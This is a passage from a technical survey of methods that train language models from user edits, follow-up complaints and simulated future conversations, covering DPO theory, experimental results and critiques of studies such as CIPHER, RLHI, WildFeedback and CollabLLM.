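A retriever can score a search query, but it can't measure whether an email sounds too formal. For writing tasks, a pipeline can use the edits people already make to a model's draft before they are willing to send it. Suppose an assistant drafts "Hi Sam, I am writing to inform you that the report is ready", and the user changes it to "Hi Sam, the report is done" and sends it. This edit gives a developer three training signals.

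- The edited version is a target text, which SFT can train the model to reproduce.
- The two versions form a preference pair, with the edited version as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one.
- The amount of editing is a cost. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Here the user deleted seven words and replaced one, so the distance is 8. Dividing by the draft's 13 words gives 0.62. Reinforcement learning can train the model to keep this number low.

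If the user sends the draft unchanged, it can still serve as a target text and its edit distance is zero, but the pair provides no training signal for DPO. The chosen and rejected responses are the same text, so their log-ratios are equal under any policy and the DPO loss has no gradient.

### A user with a hidden preference

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a simulated user for two tasks, summarising a document and turning notes into an email. The user has five style preferences for summaries and four for emails, and which one applies depends on where the document came from. For Wikipedia pages it is "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", while emails to friends about a personal problem should be informal, conversational and short, with no closing. The assistant sees neither the preference nor the source,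 so it has to infer from the text which preference applies.

GPT-4 plays the user in two stages. It first receives the document, the draft and the preference, and answers yes or no to whether the draft suits someone who likes that style. If it answers yes, the draft stands without penalty. If it answers no, it receives a second prompt to revise the draft to fit the preference.

The first stage was necessary because GPT-4 always changed something when asked directly to edit, even if the draft already met the preference. An assistant that had learned the preference perfectly would still have been penalized for edits, and the preference pairs would have included pointless changes labeled as improvements.

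The second prompt leaves out the source document, so the simulated user can change the style but can't check the facts. In one of the paper's examples, the draft is a news summary about a jewellery robbery in which the shop owner's elderly father was injured. The simulated user turns it into a children's story where the robbers "accidentally" hurt him, though nothing in the draft suggests an accident. A preference pair made from this edit would have an invented detail in its chosen response.

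CIPHER, a method from Gao and colleagues, learns from these edits without fine-tuning a model. GPT-4 describes in a short phrase the preference that an edit reveals, and the assistant reuses the description for similar documents. The best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance over 200 rounds from about 48,300 tokens to 33,000 for summaries, and from 31,100 to 8,400 for emails. When the assistant knew the true preferences, the totals were 6,600 for summaries and 1,900 for emails.

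In a small check with people, three participants edited 20 outputs, some from CIPHER and some from the assistant that knew the preferences. Their edits averaged 211 tokens for CIPHER and 98 for the informed assistant, and GPT-4's edits ranked the two in the same order. But the participants worked from the same written preferences as the simulated user and were told to leave a text alone if it complied. The check suggests that people and GPT-4 apply a given style description in roughly similar ways, but it is little evidence of how people edit when they follow their own preferences.

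### The balance equation

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) ask what can justify training on such edits. Preference learning theory usually assumes two responses sampled independently from the same model. In an edit pair, the user writes the second response by changing the first, so the theory needs an assumption about how users edit.

Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $c(x,y)$ be the expected edit cost of $y$. The best policy is the one from the DPO derivation, with low cost in place of high reward:

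$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The assumption, which Misra and colleagues call the balance equation, is that for any two responses

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

If the best policy gives $y'$ three times the probability of $y$, the user turns $y$ into $y'$ three times as often as $y'$ into $y$. Users may sometimes replace the better draft with the worse one, but they must make the reverse change more often, by the ratio of the two probabilities.

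The Bradley-Terry model then follows in a few lines. A dataset can come to contain the pair $y, y'$ in two ways. Either the model drafted $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model drafted $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. The probability that $y'$ is the preferred one is the share of the first case (leaving out $x$ for brevity):

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')} = \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}.$$

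The balance equation replaces the ratio of the two $q$ terms with $\pi^*(y)/\pi^*(y')$. Inserting the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $Z$ and the reference probabilities:

$$R = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-c(y)/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{-c(y')/\beta}} = e^{-(c(y)-c(y'))/\beta},$$

and therefore

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y)-c(y')}{\beta}\right).$$

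This is the Bradley-Terry model with reward $-c/\beta$, but the formula printed in the paper omits the division by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a cost gap of 0.2, the correct probability is σ(2), or 0.88, while the printed formula gives σ(0.2), or 0.55.

The omission also affects how to set up DPO, which has its own coefficient. With reward $-c/\beta$, DPO recovers $\pi^*$ only if that coefficient is 1. If both $\beta$ and the DPO coefficient are 0.1, the training target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-100c}$ instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-10c}$, which penalizes small differences in cost far more heavily. This is hard to see from the printed formula, where the reward appears to be $-c$ and the two coefficients seem to match. Misra and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.5 in their experiments.

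The paper's worked example of a user who satisfies the balance equation is an odd editor, who picks the best response with some extra probability and otherwise chooses at random from a fixed list, without regard to the draft. A user like Gao and colleagues', who never edits a satisfactory draft, violates the equation. If such a user turns a bad draft into a good one, the reverse edit has probability zero, so the left-hand ratio is infinite. This does little harm to the direction of the labels, since the edited version is still the better one, but DPO can no longer learn the size of the cost gap from the size of the preference.

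### When each signal should win

How well SFT works depends on how much a single edit improves the draft. Misra and colleagues assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least probability $\gamma$ of turning it directly into the best response. They prove that the gap between the distribution of edited texts and the best policy is then at most $1-\gamma$ times the gap for the drafts. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, at most a tenth of the gap remains, and if it is 0.1, as much as nine tenths may remain. SFT learns to reproduce the edited texts, so it keeps whatever gap they have, and more data of the same kind doesn't close it. SFT should outperform other methods when users fix nearly everything in one edit, or when the drafts were already close to ideal.

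DPO doesn't have this limit because it learns from the direction of the change. A user who only shortens a draft still shows a preference for shorter responses, and the policy can go further in that direction than any single edit did. The pairs need to cover the kinds of responses that the trained policy might produce, otherwise DPO's preferences among the uncovered responses aren't grounded in data. DPO should perform better when edits are partial but consistent and the policy stays fairly close to the reference model.

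Learning from cost means fitting a model that predicts the edit distance of a draft, then using reinforcement learning to find drafts with a low predicted cost. This should work best when the cost is simple to predict, the original model already produces good responses some of the time, and the pairs cover the alternatives poorly. Misra and colleagues analyse a version that assumes the highest cost consistent with the data, to avoid relying on predictions that are low by chance. They describe it as computationally impractical in general and did not run it, so their experiments test only two of the three signals.

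### Strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write the drafts and Qwen 3 32B to play the user, with preferences based on Gao and colleagues' tasks. They collected 20,000 summarisation examples and 10,000 email examples from each of two kinds of user. A strong user edits the draft to meet every part of the hidden preference, while a weak user edits for only some parts each time, such as "brief" and "second person narrative". Both have the same ideal text, but the weak user's edits move towards it more slowly.

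The table shows mean edit cost per draft over 200 test rounds, averaged across three runs. The user named in each column supplied the training edits. The test user was always strong. The combined loss is the DPO loss plus an SFT term on the edited text. The bandit, explained below, switches between the three trained policies.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
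|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

(The cost can exceed 1 because it is divided by the length of the draft, and the user's version may be longer.)

The SFT results fit the theory. On summaries, training on the strong user's edits nearly halved the cost, while training on the weak user's edits barely changed it. On emails, DPO did equally well with either user, which also fits. But on summaries, DPO did worse than no training with the strong user's edits and better than no training with the weak user's. The theory does not predict that more complete edits should hurt.

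The combined loss was by far the best on summaries, at 0.21. Since it beat SFT alone, the preference term must have contributed something, even though DPO failed on its own. But on emails with weak-user training, the combined loss did no better than the untrained model. Misra and colleagues suspect they weighted the SFT term poorly. They chose the settings that gave the highest probability to 200 held-out edits, which rewards imitation. When the edits are partial, the model that imitates them best isn't necessarily the one whose drafts need the least editing.

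### Repeated text after DPO

Training with DPO or the combined loss tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit. Changing the learning rate and other settings didn't prevent this. Misra and colleagues therefore cut off each output once it began repeating 200 consecutive characters, and they did this for every method to keep the comparison fair. The DPO costs in the table were measured with this cutoff.

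None of the available explanations fits perfectly. One is likelihood displacement, which *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links to chosen and rejected responses with similar meanings. Edit pairs seem to be an obvious case, but DPO did worst on summaries, where the strong user changed almost as many words as the drafts contained, and did well on emails, where the edits were lighter.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in DPO. When training pushes down a response that was already unlikely, the freed probability moves to the most likely tokens, and the model can get stuck repeating common phrases. According to the paper, the effect should be weaker when the rejected responses are on-policy. In this experiment they were the model's own drafts, so they were likely under the model, at least at the start of training.

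*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own models, gives a more specific cause. Meta found that DPO could lead to repetition at the end of a response if the loss included formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn. These tokens appear in every chosen and every rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability both up and down. A model that can no longer reliably predict when to stop may well repeat itself. Meta fixed this by leaving the tokens out of the loss. Misra and colleagues don't report trying this, although it would be easy to test.

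The SFT term probably helped by keeping the probability of the edited text from falling, as it did for the chosen responses in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. It evidently didn't stop the repetition here, since the combined loss needed trimming too.

### Choosing a policy during use

No single method was best in all four settings, and a developer may not know in advance whether future users will resemble those in the training data. Misra and colleagues therefore keep all three trained policies and let a bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, decide which one writes each draft. In round $t$ it picks the policy with the lowest value of

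$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $N$ is how often the policy has been used and $C$ is its total edit cost so far. The first term favours policies that have needed little editing. The second favours policies with few trials, whose averages are still unreliable. Nobody has to retrain a model, and the users' ordinary edits supply the feedback.

Misra and colleagues compare methods by their largest gap to the best method across the four settings. This gap was 0.159 for the bandit and 0.161 for the combined loss, a negligible difference given that the bandit's results varied by 0.04 between runs. On emails with strong-user training, the bandit did no better than SFT, the worst of the three policies it was choosing from. Two hundred rounds may be too few to make up for what the bandit loses by exploring when the policies perform this similarly.

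They then replaced the test user with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, without retraining anything, and the main pattern held. On summaries with strong-user training, the cost was 0.18 for the combined loss, 0.49 for SFT and 0.97 for DPO. Every cost was lower than with Qwen, including that of the untrained model, which fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on summaries and from 0.51 to 0.42 on emails. The new user apparently just edited less, so costs measured with different simulated users aren't directly comparable. The test shows that the policies hadn't merely adapted to Qwen's way of editing. But both users had the same written preferences, so it doesn't show how the policies would perform with different ones.

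### What the edit cost leaves out

Misra and colleagues leave a human study to future work. Their simulated users want the same style for a given kind of document from the first example to the twenty-thousandth, and the strong user never gets tired or decides that a draft is good enough. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can shift over time or depend on things the assistant can't see. A real user might leave a draft unedited because they are satisfied, rushed or indifferent, but the training data wouldn't distinguish these reasons.

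Reasonable evidence suggests that edit distance measures effort. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, had four accounting experts each correct 200 model-written answers and timed them. Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.68 with editing time. The experts could also paste from reference notes. When these notes were taken into account, a distance that treats a copied block as a single operation had a correlation of 0.81.

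The size of an edit can be a poor measure of how dissatisfied the user was with the draft. Correcting the time of a meeting takes one word, but the email would have been useless without the correction. A user might also rework a whole paragraph just to improve its tone slightly. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, tested edit distance as a measure in Gao and colleagues' environment. They gave assistants different subsets of the true preferences and compared the accuracy of those preferences with the resulting edit distance. The correlation was −0.43, where −1 would be ideal. It weakened to −0.09 when the simulated user wrote a text from scratch instead of editing the draft.

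One of their examples shows why. They asked GPT-4o for two haikus about hot dogs, using the same prompt, and for one plain sentence on the subject. The first haiku was 17 edits from the second but only 16 from the plain sentence. By edit distance, then, the plain sentence is the closer match, even though a user who wanted a haiku would be happy with either haiku.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also criticise the yes-or-no check in the first stage. A draft that meets only two thirds of the preference can pass, and the assistant then has no incentive to improve. Some of the preferences are also close to what models do anyway. On the email task, an assistant without access to the preference scored 0.86 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.57 for one with access. On summaries the scores were −0.74 and 1.62. The small differences between methods on the email task may be partly due to how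 little there was to learn.

A more serious problem for preference pairs is that the draft influences the edit. In another of their examples, the user wants a text for young children, but the assistant has wrongly guessed a question-and-answer format. The simulated user makes the wording childlike but leaves the questions in place. When the same user writes without a draft, the text has no questions. SFT on this edit would teach the model a format the user didn't want. DPO would get no signal against the format, because the chosen and rejected responses both have it. Their benchmark avoids this by having the user and the assistant write separately. This keeps the assistant's mistakes out of the user's text, but the text is no longer an edit, and a real user would have to do the whole job twice to provide such a text.

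## Rewrites guided by a user's follow-up message

A chat user who dislikes an answer usually can't edit it, so they send another message, such as "add some statistics", and leave the rewriting to the model. A developer can infer that the first answer fell short and, in this case, how to improve it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, turn such messages into preference pairs, an approach they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). One variant revises answers using the follow-up, and the other scores new answers against a description of the user. Most of their data comes from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

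### From a complaint to a pair

The rewriting variant has six steps.

1. Find the feedback. GPT-4o sorts each follow-up into one of four types: a new request, a retry with feedback, a retry without feedback, or praise.
2. Replace the assistant's answers. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues keep only the users' messages and have Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write new answers.
3. Rewrite. For each retry with feedback, Llama revises its previous answer in light of the follow-up. The prompt tells it not to mention the feedback, not to write much more unless the user asked for that, and to stay safe even if the user wants otherwise.
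4. Describe the user. A language model reads the user's messages from all their conversations and lists up to five preferences. This list is the persona.
5. Filter. Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model, scores both answers with the persona in view, and the pair goes if the rewrite scores below the original. A second filter, RIP, uses the rejected answer's length and score to weed out poor prompts.
6. Train with DPO, with the rewrite as the chosen response $y^+$ and the original as the rejected response $y^-$.

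The loss is the usual one, except that the persona $p$ joins the conversation $x$ in the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y^+) - \ell_\theta(y^-)\big]\Big), \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, p)}.$$

The follow-up is not part of $x$, so the policy has to learn to meet the user's later request in its first response. If the follow-up asks for statistics and the persona mentions a liking for numbers, the policy can learn to add statistics for users of that kind. If neither the original request nor the persona suggests that the user wants statistics, the policy can only learn from the pair to add them for everyone.

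Many corrections in users' follow-up messages are personal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. In the study, a model judged that only 47.9% of corrections from real chats should apply to everybody who asks the same question.

### What counts as feedback, and what is real

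By GPT-4o's count, retries with feedback make up 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat and 83% of messages after the fifth turn. Praise accounts for just 1.25%. Excluding opening requests, which can't be feedback, raises the share of retries with feedback to about 36%. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on the same dataset, reports that only about 17% of 10,000 sampled follow-ups contained negative feedback and 82% were neutral.

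The gap probably comes from the definitions. Jin and colleagues' category includes revised prompts. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in an imagined world, then asks how its social classes view the practice. They read the second question as a sign of what was missing from the first answer. But a satisfied user could just as well have asked it, in which case the pair penalizes an answer that nobody complained about.

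People wrote only the users' messages in these pairs. Models wrote the original answers, the rewrites and the personas, and a model assigned the scores. Because Llama's answers replace ChatGPT's, each complaint is about an answer that is no longer in the pair. For example, one user asked for a 2,000-word essay and objected to ChatGPT's with "i said 2000 + word", but Llama's essay might have been longer. The score filter may remove some of these mismatches, but it doesn't check whether the complaint fits the new answer.

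### A simulated user for maths

Jin and colleagues found no open dataset of real users discussing hard reasoning problems, so they simulated one. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators marked each step of model-written maths solutions as correct or not. The simulated user, who has no persona in this branch, poses the problem, receives the wrong solution and comments on the first faulty step, for example "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without saying what the error is or how to fix it. Llama then revises the solution, and the two versions form a pair.

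Training on these pairs raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, where accuracy rose from 26.3% to 33.1%. On the two maths benchmarks, accuracy rose by 5.2 points on Minerva and 3.9 points on OlympiadBench.

The simulated user's comments are brief, but they draw on expensive human error labels. A language model playing the user, or a real student, would have to find the first mistake without these labels. The result therefore shows what a model can learn from someone who reliably spots errors.

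The experiment also lacks a control in which Llama rewrites the solutions without the comment. The rejected solutions came from a different model, so the solutions in each pair differ in more than the correction. A broad change in how Llama lays out its answers might also explain the gains outside maths, which Jin and colleagues see as evidence of generalisation.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, mostly on code and maths, and asked Qwen3-8B to improve the answers. It fixed 49% without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. Comments like those of the maths user, who says where the problem is but not what it is, would probably give a rate between 60% and 66%. They probably improved Llama's rewrites, though perhaps not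 by much.

### Scoring answers without a follow-up

Many requests have no informative follow-up. For these, RLHI's other variant samples 64 answers $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(64)}$ from Llama and has Athene-RM-8B score each one, given the conversation and the persona. The extremes form the pair:

$$y^+ = \arg\max_n\, r\big(y^{(n)} \mid x, p\big), \qquad y^- = \arg\min_n\, r\big(y^{(n)} \mid x, p\big).$$

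The reward model's score is used in place of the user's verdict, and the highest-scoring of 64 candidates may be one that the model overrates. Training is online, with new candidates generated by the current policy, whereas the rewriting variant uses a fixed set of pairs.

### Results on user-based and standard tests

Jin and colleagues built a test from 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each, holding out each user's last five. At every turn of the held-out conversations, OpenAI's o3 compared the trained model's answer with ChatGPT's original on personalisation, instruction-following and overall preference, using a persona it wrote from the user's earlier conversations.

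The table gives win rates in per cent for models tested without a persona in the prompt. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 mostly technical questions. "Rewrites from scratch" come from a version of the pipeline in which Llama answers again without seeing its first answer or the feedback. "Generic scoring" is the scoring variant without personas.

| Training | Personalisation | Instructions | Overall | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
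|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Guided rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Generic scoring | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Persona-aware scoring | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Rewrites guided by the user's follow-up message beat rewrites from scratch by 5.7 points overall. The lead was 9.8 points on opening requests and 4.0 on later turns, which fits the method's aim of teaching the policy to anticipate corrections. The guidance made almost no difference on the standard benchmarks.

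Persona-aware scoring mainly improved personalisation. It added less than a point to the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, where there is no user to adapt to. Without the correction, its lead over generic scoring was ten points (83.4 against 73.3), so the persona-aware model probably writes longer answers. The personalisation score is also not fully independent of the training data, because the judge wrote its personas with the same prompt that produced the training personas. A high score means that the answers suit a model's description of the user, which may not match what the user wants.

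Ten people each judged 50 randomly chosen turns without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time, and the model trained with persona-aware scoring 74.0% of the time. This is decent evidence that the models improved. But the participants were judging on behalf of strangers, and because the only reported comparisons are with the untrained model, we can't tell whether the follow-ups or the personas caused the improvement.

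Pairs from 1,268 users gave better results than the same number of pairs from ten heavy users, and *WildReward* also reports that more users yield a stronger reward model. But ten people also ask about fewer subjects, so the benefit may come from the range of requests as much as from the range of preferences.

### How much of the gain comes from users

Guided rewrites gained 19.5 points overall, and rewrites from scratch gained 13.8. In the from-scratch baseline, users' complaints still determined which answers to replace, but Llama wrote the replacements without being given the complaints. If this baseline used the same score filter, as its description implies, it is close to having the reward model pick the better of two answers.

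The filtering ablation also suggests that much of the improvement came from the reward model. Without quality filtering, guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the standard ones. With filtering, Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 and 17.7. Their main results imply 19.5 and 22.1 instead, but the filter accounts for most of the gain on either set of figures. The filter removes some plainly bad data, such as unclear prompts and harmful feedback, but which pairs count as bad depends largely on the reward model's scores.

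The reward model alone seems to be enough to raise scores on standard benchmarks. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also from Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama model with the same reward model on opening requests from WildChat, without follow-ups or personas. Online DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 27.3 to 83.1, compared with 77.9 for persona-aware scoring. The comparison is rough because the untrained model's score differs between the two papers.

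Lanchantin and colleagues also found that DPO on a fixed set of pairs reached only 53.2. The large gap on AlpacaEval 2 between RLHI's two variants may therefore reflect online training more than the value of follow-ups. Jin and colleagues attribute it instead to the mismatch between WildChat's long conversations and the benchmarks' single, difficult prompts.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, offer a way to estimate what follow-ups contribute without a reward model. Their method needs no rewrites or pairs. It takes a logged answer and compares two probabilities that the policy gives each token, $q_i^{\text{with}}$ when the follow-up is in the prompt and $q_i^{\text{without}}$ when it isn't:

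$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i^{\text{with}}}{q_i^{\text{without}}}.$$

Training makes tokens with positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with negative $A_i$ less likely. If the user asks for a more formal email, "Hey" gets a large negative $A_i$. If the user changes the subject, $A_i$ stays near zero for all tokens, so the method depends less on a classifier to separate feedback from new requests.

Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations rich in feedback raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3 to 51.9, while training on randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7. These gains are about as small as RLHI's gains without filtering, although Qwen started from a higher score.

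Simulated users produced much larger effects. A smaller Qwen model beat its untrained version over 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who always wanted concise, casual answers. Few real users are so consistent, and Qwen3-8B both wrote this user's messages and judged the results.

### Scorers can miss a good correction

The small effect of follow-ups could also mean that automatic scorers undervalue answers that use them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o mini write two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint, one using the feedback and one from scratch. A reward model that received only the original request preferred the answer based on feedback 19% of the time. When it also received the follow-up, it preferred that answer 48% of the time.

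Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the new answers, with mixed results. With WildChat data, using the feedback raised the score of Vicuna-7B, an older open model, from 6.38 to 6.86 on the short questions of MT-Bench. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4. One possible reason, they suggest, is that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

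Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the models that score the rewrites. On complaints from real chats, Gemini 3 Flash's rewrites resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases when it was given the user's feedback and 70% when it wasn't. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 53% and 26%. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model used as the judge, preferred the rewrites made without feedback. Even when only the rewrite made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

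The figures for real chats are unreliable because the automatic check for whether an issue was resolved agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For the planted errors, kappa was 0.81, and the judge chose the corrected answer 81% of the time for Qwen's rewrites but only 55% for Gemini's. Errors that Gemini couldn't fix unaided were evidently also hard for the judge, a stronger Gemini model, to notice.

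RLHI's filter may have the same weakness. In the formula, the reward model's inputs include the conversation and the persona but not the follow-up. A rewrite that does what the user asked can therefore score below the original, and the filter would discard it. Some of the discarded pairs may be the most informative, since they contain corrections that would not have come from the policy or the reward model alone.

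Showing the scorer the user's follow-up is an easy remedy worth testing, but the follow-up can't be the only criterion. *WildReward* notes that users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a request, and Liu and colleagues found users praising models for answering requests the models should have refused.

### Pairs from complaints, refinements and web text

Three other methods also make pairs without asking anyone to compare answers, but they take different things from users.

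| Method | What a person supplies | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback | A complaint in a real chat | A new answer that follows the user's stated preferences | The answer that drew the complaint |
| SynPO | Nothing | The current model's answer, after refinement | The starting model's answer |
| PUGC | A text written for other readers | The policy's highest-scoring answer | The policy's lowest-scoring answer |

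*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to RLHI. It used GPT-4 to search WildChat for signs of user satisfaction and dissatisfaction, with nine criteria for each. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new answer to match, with an added instruction to be safe. This produced 20,281 preference pairs. Unlike RLHI, this version keeps ChatGPT's original answer as the rejected one, so the user's complaint is about the text being rejected.

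In another version, a smaller model writes both answers but uses the summary only for the chosen one. The chosen answer matched the user's preferences better in only about half of these pairs, and Shi and colleagues discarded the rest.

The WildFeedback paper compared its dataset with pairs built on prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard collection, where GPT-4 wrote two answers and picked the better one. On AlpacaEval 2, training on WildFeedback's GPT-4 version rather than the UltraFeedback pairs raised scores by 2.4 points for Phi 3 and 2.0 for Llama 3, but lowered them by 1.2 for Qwen 2. Both datasets improved all three models by much more than these differences, so, as with RLHI, most of the benchmark gain didn't depend on what users had complained about. WildFeedback's advantage was clearer on held-out requests from dissatisfied users, when the judge had the users' preferences as a checklist.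 In that test, Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback won 50.8% of comparisons with the version trained on UltraFeedback, and some of the rest were ties.

SynPO, the self-improvement method of Dong and colleagues, involves no user. Its refining model is trained on GPT-4 Turbo answers, which set the direction of improvement as the user's follow-up does in RLHI. After four rounds of SynPO, Mistral-7B scored 7.9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than a version trained on its own judgements. On Arena-Hard, however, SynPO's score fell from 24.1 to 22.8 in the last round. A fixed set of example answers can keep a model improving for a while, but it doesn't show what any particular user found lacking.

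In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe PUGC, a method in which a model reads a web post and writes a question that an imagined reader might have and the post would answer. For a post that recommends a cast-iron pan for steak, the question might be which cooking method is best. The same model checks that the post contains enough information to answer the question. The policy then samples several answers, and a judge model scores them using the post as a reference. The post itself is never used as the chosen response.

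Using 60,000 texts, PUGC raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score from 17.1 to 35.9. The same procedure reached 26.6 with UltraFeedback prompts and no reference text. The reference text made the scores more reliable, raising the judge's agreement with GPT-4 Turbo from 55% to 66% on 202 pairs. Filtering the texts for quality had little effect.

It is less clear that the method captures the preferences of the people who wrote the texts. The sources include code and an instruction-tuning dataset as well as forum posts, and a factual reference would help a judge even if it expressed no preference. A test on book reviews fits Tan and colleagues' idea better, since reviews express their writers' opinions. The model trained with the reviews as references won 27.1% of comparisons against one trained without them, lost 17.4% and tied the rest.

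## Replies ranked by simulated future conversations

Real follow-up messages exist only for answers that an assistant gave. To compare one of these answers with an alternative, a developer needs to know how the conversation would have continued after each. A simulated user can supply both continuations.

Ranking replies by simulated future conversations matters most when the better reply is a question. In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One assistant writes the function immediately and also strips out punctuation and common words. Another asks which splitting tool the user wants and how much error handling they need, and adds that it will keep the punctuation unless told otherwise. The first reply scored higher with a judge model that rated only helpfulness, because it looked more complete.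 Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, since the first function was wrong and the second reply contained no function, but only the second conversation ended with working code.

Human annotators may make the same mistake as the judge. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that annotators who see only a single turn favour a complete answer that guesses at the user's meaning over a clarifying question.

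### The multiturn-aware reward

CollabLLM scores a reply by the conversations it leads to. The simulated user has a hidden goal $g$, such as an article it wants written or a maths problem it wants solved, and the developer has a reference solution $y_g$. After a history $h$ and a candidate reply $m$, the simulator and the assistant carry on talking. The multiturn-aware reward is the expected score of the whole conversation over the possible continuations $f$:

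$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

In practice, Wu and colleagues average over three sampled continuations. The score of each conversation has three parts:

$$R = S(\hat{y}, y_g) - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J.$$

- $S$ is task success. It compares $\hat{y}$, the final solution extracted from the conversation, with the reference. For documents it is BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. For code and maths it depends on whether the solution is correct.
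- $N$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. The penalty can't exceed 1.
- $J$ is a judge model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, from 0 to 1.

The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens for code and maths, where $\lambda$ is 0.0005, and at 10,000 tokens for documents, where $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The untrained model generated 3,400 tokens in an average maths conversation, so cutting a few hundred tokens from a conversation of that length would not reduce the penalty.

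To build the DPO dataset, Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o write several candidate replies at each turn, then pair a higher-scoring reply with a lower-scoring one. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, which becomes part of the history for the next pair.

### Two replies and six simulated conversations

In an invented example, a user asks for help with a speech for their sister's wedding. The user's hidden goal is a short, funny speech about the years the siblings shared a flat. Reply A is a full, formal speech. Reply B asks how long the speech should be and whether the user has a story to tell. The simulator continues each conversation three times, with $\lambda$ set to 0.0001.

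| Conversation | Task success | Tokens | Penalty | Interactivity | Score |
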